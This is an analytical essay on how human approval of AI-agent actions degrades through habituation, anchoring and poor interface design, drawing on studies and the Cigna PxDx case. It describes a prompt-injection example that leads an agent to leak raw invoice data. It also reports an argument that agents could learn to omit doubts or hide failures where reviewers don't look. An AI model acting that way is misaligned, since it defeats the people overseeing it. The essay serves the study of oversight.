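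Such misses barely lower a searcher's overall accuracy. In a set of 10,000 bags with no false alarms, if 1% of the bags contain a target, a searcher who misses 30% of the targets misses 30 bags and judges 99.7% of all bags correctly. If 50% contain a target, a searcher who misses only 7% of the targets misses 350 bags and judges 96.5% correctly, which is a lower score despite finding a much larger share of the targets.

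Later experiments found that when targets are rare, people say "present" less often, so both correct detections and false alarms fall, and they say "absent" sooner. Eye tracking in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also shows that they look at fewer of the objects in each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another cause of missed targets, which is that people get so used to the hand movement for "absent" that they make it too early. The equivalent for the clerk is pressing Approve too early on the next refund.

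Part of the change can be sensible. If b is the share of refunds that are fraudulent, a clerk with only Approve and Reject should reject when:

(chance of this evidence if fraudulent) / (chance of this evidence if honest) > (R/A) × (1 − b)/b

With a false approval costing $1,000 and a false rejection $20, R/A is 0.02. If half of all refunds were fraudulent, the clerk should reject even when the evidence mildly favoured the customer. If only one in 200 were fraudulent, the clerk should reject only when the evidence was at least about four times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest customer. A careful clerk will therefore let a larger share of frauds through when fraud is rare. But this reasoning covers only evidence the clerk has looked at, and the eye-tracking results suggest that people also look less.

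Researchers have found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners as well as untrained volunteers. Drivers also notice road hazards less often when the hazards are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when they inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the ordinary searches, and this also increased false alarms. Monetary rewards may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster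 and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still affected their searches more than reward did.

These miss rates come from searching X-ray images, so they may not carry over to approval prompts, where people read a command or a refund notice. A more direct test is to put one bad request among many good ones and see who stops it.

### One dangerous command

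Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports a test for which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They used the coding agent Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour the study examined.

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic submitted the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that can replace the user's approval.

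The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each stopped a command that the other allowed, and those figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

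If a tester and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than auto mode would have caught alone. The gain would have been small because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation, although those who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it assigned the timing at random.

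Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so habits formed during the session can't be the main reason for the misses. Some testers may have brought the habit from other tools, and others may not have understood the commands. The setting probably mattered too. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, but the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

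Reviewers did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people reviewed an agent's actions as it worked and approved 40.3% of those that went beyond their task. Each person faced seven such actions instead of one, which may have kept them alert, but the actions and the setting were also different.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. In a comment also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but noted that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent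 confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

### Four hundred code reviewers

The testers' sessions were short compared with months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects during the first seven months of 2025. The agents submitted pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and reviewers could approve them, request changes or just comment. Each person reviewed at least ten pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

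Yu and colleagues put the reviews in order of the reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths, or deciles.

| Measure | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points while comments fell by 22%. The approval rate rose less between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's work, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. Even in the last decile, most reviews were not approvals.

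Yu and colleagues tested some of the explanations other than habit for the rise in approval of the agents' changes. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, when it was about 10 points lower than for the agents' changes. This suggests that reviewers had not simply grown more lenient. The agents' proposals did not get shorter either. When Yu and colleagues estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for each reviewer, experience explained more of the rise.

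None of these controls is conclusive. Teams may have begun giving easy jobs to agents and keeping hard ones for people, which could raise the approval rate for agents and lower it for people. The length of a change is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Reviewers also gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate with as few as ten reviews per person. When agents were considered separately, the rise was statistically clear only for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin it was 3.8 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

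Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, which is the biggest gap in their study. All four main agents received updates in 2025. If their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

Yu and colleagues think the comments favour habituation over well-founded trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. But comments are partly complaints, so if the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more of it and have less to say. The drop in comments therefore fits either explanation.

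The median time from a change's submission to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the reviewers' earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. This includes time waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading the code.

### Reflex or justified trust

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity, the AI search company, has raised the same concern about "approval fatigue".

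A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully users review, because most prompts are for routine commands such as running a test. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%, which is more than real users do. Many of the rejected 3% may be harmless commands that the user didn't want. Someone who reads every prompt and someone who reads almost none could both approve 97%.

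Approving a command without reading it can even be reasonable. If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour and a command takes six seconds to read, each reading costs 10 cents. If one command in 10,000 would do $500 of damage, approving without reading loses 5 cents per command on average, so reading isn't worth the time. If the same mistake would delete a customer database and cost $50,000, the average loss is $5, and the programmer should read every command. A programmer with justified trust would therefore skim commands in a throwaway folder and slow down when they could affect the database, whereas one acting from habit would skim in both cases.

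Some evidence suggests that users pay attention selectively. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so the people who approve nearly every command do not approve everything. But plans are easier to read than commands and affect more of the work, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also describes Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each action (management by consent) to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong (management by exception).

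The dangerous-command experiment is better evidence that people approve by reflex. Seeing fifty safe prompts is a good reason to trust the agent a little more, but not to approve a clearly dangerous command after reading it. The fall from 17% to 5% therefore suggests that testers were reading less, or at least taking in less of what they read. It doesn't show that reading less was a mistake, because the testers had no project of their own to lose.

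Some evidence from real work suggests that people also approve harmful actions. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. Flagged sessions are not typical, so the overall rate must be much lower. Users may also have understood some of the risks they took.

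Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) says people make similar choices to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These users may be fatigued, or they may be making a sensible decision because their files are easy to restore.

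Three kinds of data would help distinguish reflexive approval from justified trust. The first is how often reviewers catch known bad requests in their own projects, at both low and high stakes. The second is whether they spend longer on requests that could do more damage. The third, which would be the best evidence for code, is how often approved changes later needed repair. If repairs became rarer while approvals rose, the reviewers' growing trust would look justified.

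*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that without such data, software that adjusts permissions to a user's past decisions could easily mistake habit for preference.

### Cigna's batch denials

The claims review process at the health insurer Cigna reportedly made quick sign-off routine. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared each test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. Claims that didn't match went to the company's medical directors, who are doctors, for denial. The directors were approving the software's proposal to refuse payment, so a mistaken approval left a patient or clinic with an unpaid bill.

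According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the directors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Habit takes time to form, but batch sign-off can remove individual examination from the first day. The other conditions were also present, since the claims were similar and the directors received a monthly scorecard of how many they had handled. A former executive said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, often more than the claim was worth, so reading each claim closely would have eliminated the savings.

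A director could sign tens of thousands of denials and hear about very few mistakes. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Feedback was also slow. Cigna refused to pay for one man's $350 vitamin D test, which had found a deficiency. He appealed and lost, then won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test.

Cigna called the story inaccurate. Its public reply described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes without an algorithm or AI. Cigna said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment. It added that 94% of the claims were paid automatically and that directors reviewed the ones whose codes didn't match. The 94% figure is little evidence of the quality of review, because the dispute is over the other claims.

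Patients sued Cigna in California. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the system. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that this could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also found that at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

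At that stage, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling addresses what would follow if the 1.2-second figure were correct and doesn't establish that it is. The judge also dismissed some of the legal claims. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because they did not dispute Cigna's evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it.

In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the figure inaccurate and wrote that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed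 October 29 as the date for the patients' request to sue on behalf of a larger group. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

Cigna's defence is a version of the justified-trust argument. If the coverage policy is right and the codes don't match, a doctor may need very little time to agree with the software. But a matching rule can't detect a wrongly entered code or an unusual patient, which is where a doctor's judgment could help. Appeals would be a poor measure of how often the rule missed such cases, because few people appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than most. Independent doctors could measure this better by reviewing a random sample of the denials against the patients' files.

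## How the AI's proposal sways the reviewer

A reviewer who reads every request carefully can still make a mistake because they see the agent's recommendation before forming their own judgment. Suppose the $900 refund is the first case of the morning, so the clerk is neither tired nor clicking out of habit. The notice reads, "No delivery scan found. Full refund recommended." The clerk opens the tracking history already knowing the agent's conclusion, which can affect where they look and how they interpret what they find.

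Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to the first answer they see. A clerk who would have offered $700 for a scratched laptop may settle on $800 after seeing a proposal of $900. People also tend to look for evidence that supports the answer they already have. A clerk told that a parcel never arrived may check that there is no scan at the customer's address, but never look for a neighbour's signature.

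An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as approving the refund despite the scan. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the agent doesn't mention that the customer has reported three lost laptops this year, and the clerk doesn't check. An approval screen is weakest against the agent's own omissions, because the clerk has nothing to reject if the agent should have proposed freezing the account and didn't.

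### Counting the agent's opinion twice

Following the agent is sensible when it has information the clerk lacks. Giving weight to the agent's recommendation is a problem when the clerk has better evidence.

Suppose one refund in 200 is fraudulent, and a delivery scan is 50 times as likely to turn up in a fraudulent case as in an honest one. After finding a scan that the agent missed, the clerk should put the chance of fraud at about 20%. But the clerk may think, "The agent is usually right, and it recommended a refund", and treat this as separate evidence that multiplies the odds of honesty by 20. The estimate then falls to about 1.2%. A clerk with only two buttons would approve the refund, because the estimate is below the 2% threshold. The clerk should have given the agent's recommendation almost no weight, because the agent based it on there being no scan.

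Doctors can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Fifty images are too few for radiologists to form much of a habit of accepting the suggestions.

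Wrong suggestions can also lead to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners that patients didn't need.

*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes research in which physicians accepted correct diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. The order of the correct and incorrect suggestions made no difference, so a run of good advice probably wasn't the cause.

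People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. The clerk can check a tracking number in a minute, but a programmer may need an hour to work out what a long script would do.

### Thirty airline pilots

Many pilots prefer management by consent because it keeps them in control. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well pilots use that control. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots had to notice to stop the automation from doing something they didn't want.

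In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish conflicts over the goal from conflicts over how the automation carries it out. The table adds an equivalent for the refund desk.

| Conflict | In the cockpit | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks another restriction on the flight | The refund breaks the shop's policy |
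| Impossible goal | The clearance is to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | The refund is for an order that doesn't exist |
| Automation does less than expected | It carries out only part of the clearance | It pays the refund but leaves the complaint open |
| Automation does more than expected | It also deletes altitude limits the pilot wanted to keep | It also closes the customer's account |
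| Automation works in an unexpected way | It reaches the target by a method the pilot didn't want | It pays the money to an old card |

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worse when the problem was in how the automation carried out a clearance, and were most likely to miss such a problem when the automation did more than they expected.

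Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are hard to notice. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular instruments to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. They find a skipped step because they look for it, but nothing prompts them to look for a step that shouldn't be there. For instance, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots often don't notice the deletion.

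Olson also gives results from a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment. Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Pilots whose software automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer knew less about the state of their aircraft and were less likely to spot a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot that wasn't broken.

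Automatic loading isn't always harmful. Olson cites other research in which automation may have helped pilots better understand their route and nearby hazards, since they no longer had to concentrate on the details of flying. A clerk who doesn't have to type in refunds might likewise have more time to think about fraud, but might also know less about each order.

Time pressure makes people use less of the available information and settle on one strategy, according to research Olson summarises. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected offer of a straight-in approach, which left them little time. They entered "R" into the flight computer for a point called Rozo, but "R" stood for a different radio beacon. They took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft had turned the wrong way, and it hit a mountain.

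Every flight in Olson and Sarter's experiment contained a conflict, so rarity can't easily explain the misses as it could in the baggage searches. The sample was small, with thirty pilots of one aircraft type, and modern agents can give better explanations than a 1990s flight computer. But the pilots could already refuse and often didn't know that they should, so adding a Reject button would not have fixed the problem. A second reviewer might not help either. Olson notes that the other crew member catches relatively few errors because both pilots understand the situation in much the same way.

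### Attention has to come from somewhere

Automation complacency is easier to understand as a way of dividing attention than as laziness. Suppose the clerk also spends 40 minutes of every hour answering the phone, and 40 refunds arrive in that hour. That leaves 30 seconds per refund, half the time a proper check takes. The clerk takes the time from the refunds because callers complain when they are ignored, whereas a rushed check draws no complaint and the agent is nearly always right.

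Olson describes a similar case from 1972, when the crew of an Eastern Airlines flight over the Florida Everglades were so preoccupied with a burned-out landing gear light that they didn't notice the aircraft slowly descending, and it crashed.

Automation frees attention only if it reduces work when people are busy. In airliners, it has tended to reduce the workload in cruise, when pilots have little to do, and increase it during departure and arrival, when they are busiest. An approval queue can have the same problem. If the agent handles the easy cases alone and sends the clerk everything else during the evening rush, the clerk's average workload may fall while the time available for each difficult case shrinks.

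Taking the phone away during the rush would reduce complacency, but not automation bias.

### Doctors and drafted messages

Many hospitals now give doctors AI drafts of replies to patients. The doctor can send the draft, rewrite any part of it or start again, which is more options than reviewers of AI proposals usually have.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham found that 58% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients were acceptable without editing, but 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited. At that rate, in a clinic that gets 100 messages a day, about seven patients would depend on a doctor noticing the problem.

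*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. They often felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. If more than half of such drafts are acceptable as they are, clinicians must be changing many that they could have sent unedited, so they don't seem to be approving drafts automatically.

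A reviewer can edit a draft without checking it. A doctor might shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that it should have told the patient to go to hospital. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. The draft determines which topics the doctor thinks about, even if the doctor rewrites every sentence.

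The same review also cites good evidence that human review works. Clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed them. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, the clerk could review about 13 refunds an hour, so these results are weak evidence about a reviewer who has a few seconds and two buttons.

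### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also give a machine's advice too little weight. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 physicians, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained about an eighth of what they could have by copying its answers.

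Some doctors may have rejected good advice, while others may never have received it because they asked the model poor questions. An approval screen removes the second problem because it already shows the agent's answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they are also trained in using AI.

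False rejections can make a review cost more than it saves. Suppose the clerk catches half of all frauds but also wrongly rejects 5% of honest refunds. Among 200 refunds with one fraud, the agent alone would make one mistake, while the agent and clerk together would make about ten. If each false rejection costs $20, the review is still worthwhile, because it saves $500 on average and costs $199 in false rejections plus $100 of the clerk's time. If each false rejection also makes a customer lose $200, the false rejections cost about $2,200, and the shop should drop the review or make it more selective.

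Telling reviewers to be more suspicious isn't a reliable fix either. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, as one would expect, but so were pilots with low trust in the automation. The reason isn't clear, but pilots who distrusted the automation may have used it less and not known what to expect from it.

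Expertise helps, but not enough to rely on. The accuracy of Dratsch's most experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong, a smaller drop than the beginners'. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports more false agreement among junior trainees and non-specialists. In Olson's account, however, pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their aircraft were the least likely to detect the automation's inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to replace it. A shop might similarly find that its weakest reviewers are second-year clerks it no longer supervises.

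Making reviewers accountable could reduce the bias if they have to justify their decisions from the evidence, but it could make the bias worse if "the agent recommended it" counts as a good excuse.

### Losing the skill to object

Reviewers may lose their expertise if the agent does most of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, which described an irony of automation: as a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails.

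At the refund desk, this argument would apply to a clerk who used to investigate lost parcels and now reads the agent's summaries. After a year, the clerk has forgotten which couriers scan parcels before delivering them, and a colleague hired after the agent arrived never learned. Both find it harder to see what is wrong with a proposal, so they approve more proposals and get even less practice investigating.

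Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent may learn from these approvals. Suppose clerks approve 98% of proposals with a short, confident summary and 90% of those that list the doubts, although both are equally sound. Training that rewards approval would then favour leaving out the doubts, which would make proposals more persuasive but no more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent that can predict what a reviewer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts, with the same effect.

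Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and requires the person to follow a plan as the plan runs. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools would solve the problem, but doubt that any interface can make up for long sessions or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

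It is plausible that approving an agent's proposals makes people worse at reviewing them, but most of the evidence is indirect. Some comes from developers' own accounts of boredom, and some from studies of people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than to review one. This evidence supports the claim that people lose skills they stop using, but it doesn't establish that reviewers get worse at reviewing. They may also learn which mistakes the agent tends to make. A direct test would measure how well clerks investigate refunds without the agent, before and after several months of reviewing, and compare them with clerks who had kept doing the work themselves.

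### Whether the number of buttons matters

Giving reviewers fewer options could strengthen anchoring. A clerk who enters an amount must work out what the refund should be, but a clerk who can only approve or reject just has to decide whether $900 is acceptable. None of the experiments above gave reviewers the same proposals with different numbers of options, so they can't show whether this happens. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, people could only accept or reject a machine's diagnosis of a network fault, but the experiment varied the machine's stated confidence, not the number of options. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider research gap, with most work on overseeing AI either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

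Giving reviewers more options doesn't remove the bias. The radiologists in Dratsch's study could choose from several categories, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could choose any combination of three treatments, yet wrong AI suggestions swayed both groups.

Even if the number of buttons doesn't affect what the clerk thinks, it can change how much harm the bias does. Suppose the agent proposes $900 for a scratched laptop. Seeing this figure moves the clerk's estimate halfway to $900, and the clerk approves any proposal within $150 of the new estimate. Assume the clerk's original estimate was correct.

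| Clerk's own estimate | Estimate after seeing $900 | With Approve and Reject | With an Edit button |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $850 | Approves $900 | Pays $850 |
| $700 | $800 | Approves $900 | Pays $800 |
| $500 | $700 | Rejects | Pays $700 |

In the $700 case, anchoring leads the clerk to approve a proposal they would otherwise have rejected. The shop overpays by $200 with only Approve and Reject buttons, compared with $100 if there is also an Edit button. In the $500 case, the Edit button does more harm because the anchored clerk uses it to pay $200 too much. With only two buttons, the clerk would reject the proposal, as an unbiased clerk would. An Escalate button can also limit the damage. The clerk who found the delivery scan but put the risk at 1.2% would approve the proposal if the only other choice were to reject it, but would send the case to a supervisor if there were an Escalate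 button.

An experiment could separate these effects by randomly giving reviewers two, three or four buttons for responding to the same proposals, some of which are wrong, and then asking every reviewer what they thought the right answer was. Another group would judge the cases without seeing any proposals. If reviewers' opinions moved equally far towards the agent's proposals however many buttons they had, the number of buttons would only be changing how the bias showed up in their responses. If opinions moved further with fewer buttons, limiting the choices would be making the bias worse.

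## How information, defaults and effort change the answer

A clerk may answer the same refund request differently on two screens with identical buttons. One screen might show only a name and "$900" while the other also shows the tracking history. One might let the clerk reject with a click while the other requires a written explanation.

### Four screens for the same request

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless but complete something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains an attacker's instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the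 tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The first, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third, a full log, also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but stated the action's consequences above the buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and highlighted the events behind them. Volunteers still had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the instructions.

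| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29 out of 120 when those facts were rearranged. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. So the statement of consequences probably helped, but it may have made no difference.

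Some of the overall improvement could come from greater suspicion alone, since people who reject more requests of every kind also reject more unsafe ones. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated with a standard detection model, which assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for both legitimate and unsafe requests. Under this model, if the plain-prompt group had only become more suspicious, until it approved 85.8% of legitimate requests, it would still have approved about 43% of unsafe ones. The group with the statement approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, so most of the gain seems to come from better judgment.

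The better screen would be only just worthwhile for the shop. If the same rates applied to 200 refund requests, one of them fraudulent, switching from the plain prompt to the statement of consequences would save about $308 in false approvals but cost $232 in false rejections and $28 in the clerk's time. If each wrongly refused customer also lost $200, the false rejections would cost about $2,550. The estimate of false rejections is shaky because it depends on a difference of seven legitimate requests out of 120.

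The volunteers were unpaid, and half of the requests they reviewed were bad, which probably kept them more alert than a clerk who sees one fraud in 200. The statement also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. The group with the log and the group with the statement each approved 7 of 30 such requests.

A real system would also have to work out the consequences by itself. Hossain and colleagues built software that records what an agent does and traces where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and lacked the evidence to judge the other six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers respond to incorrect ones.

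### Commands that hide their effects

The plain prompt in that experiment described the action in words. Coding agents often show the command they want to run instead, and a user can read it in full without understanding what it will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was part of the cause in 105 reports. Automatic approval was the problem in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do.

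In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, replaced the word and then searched the file for both words. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command for editing files directly, so a user who wanted to change one word could have allowed many later edits.

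Short commands can be just as unclear. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. `cargo build` normally compiles a program, but if the program relies on a malicious package, the command can read the user's private login key. Showing the exact details wouldn't help here, because the user already has the exact command.

One solution is to run the command first and hold back its changes. The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that does this and lists the files the agent modified, deleted or renamed. The user can then approve or discard the changes. This doesn't work for secrets, because once the agent has read a key, nobody can undo that. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

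We can't tell from the 290 reports how often unclear prompts cause harm. People mostly publish a report when something has gone wrong, and nobody counted the unclear prompts that users approved safely.

### Clearer traces and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, which are records of the steps an agent took, to find the agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user.

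In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed.

The next study compared ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and an agent can make mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan.

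Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this version with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants used each screen to judge four answers, two of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
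| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the checklist, but they were only slightly more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. All three differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The time estimate is also compatible with no effect, and the confidence estimate only narrowly excludes it.

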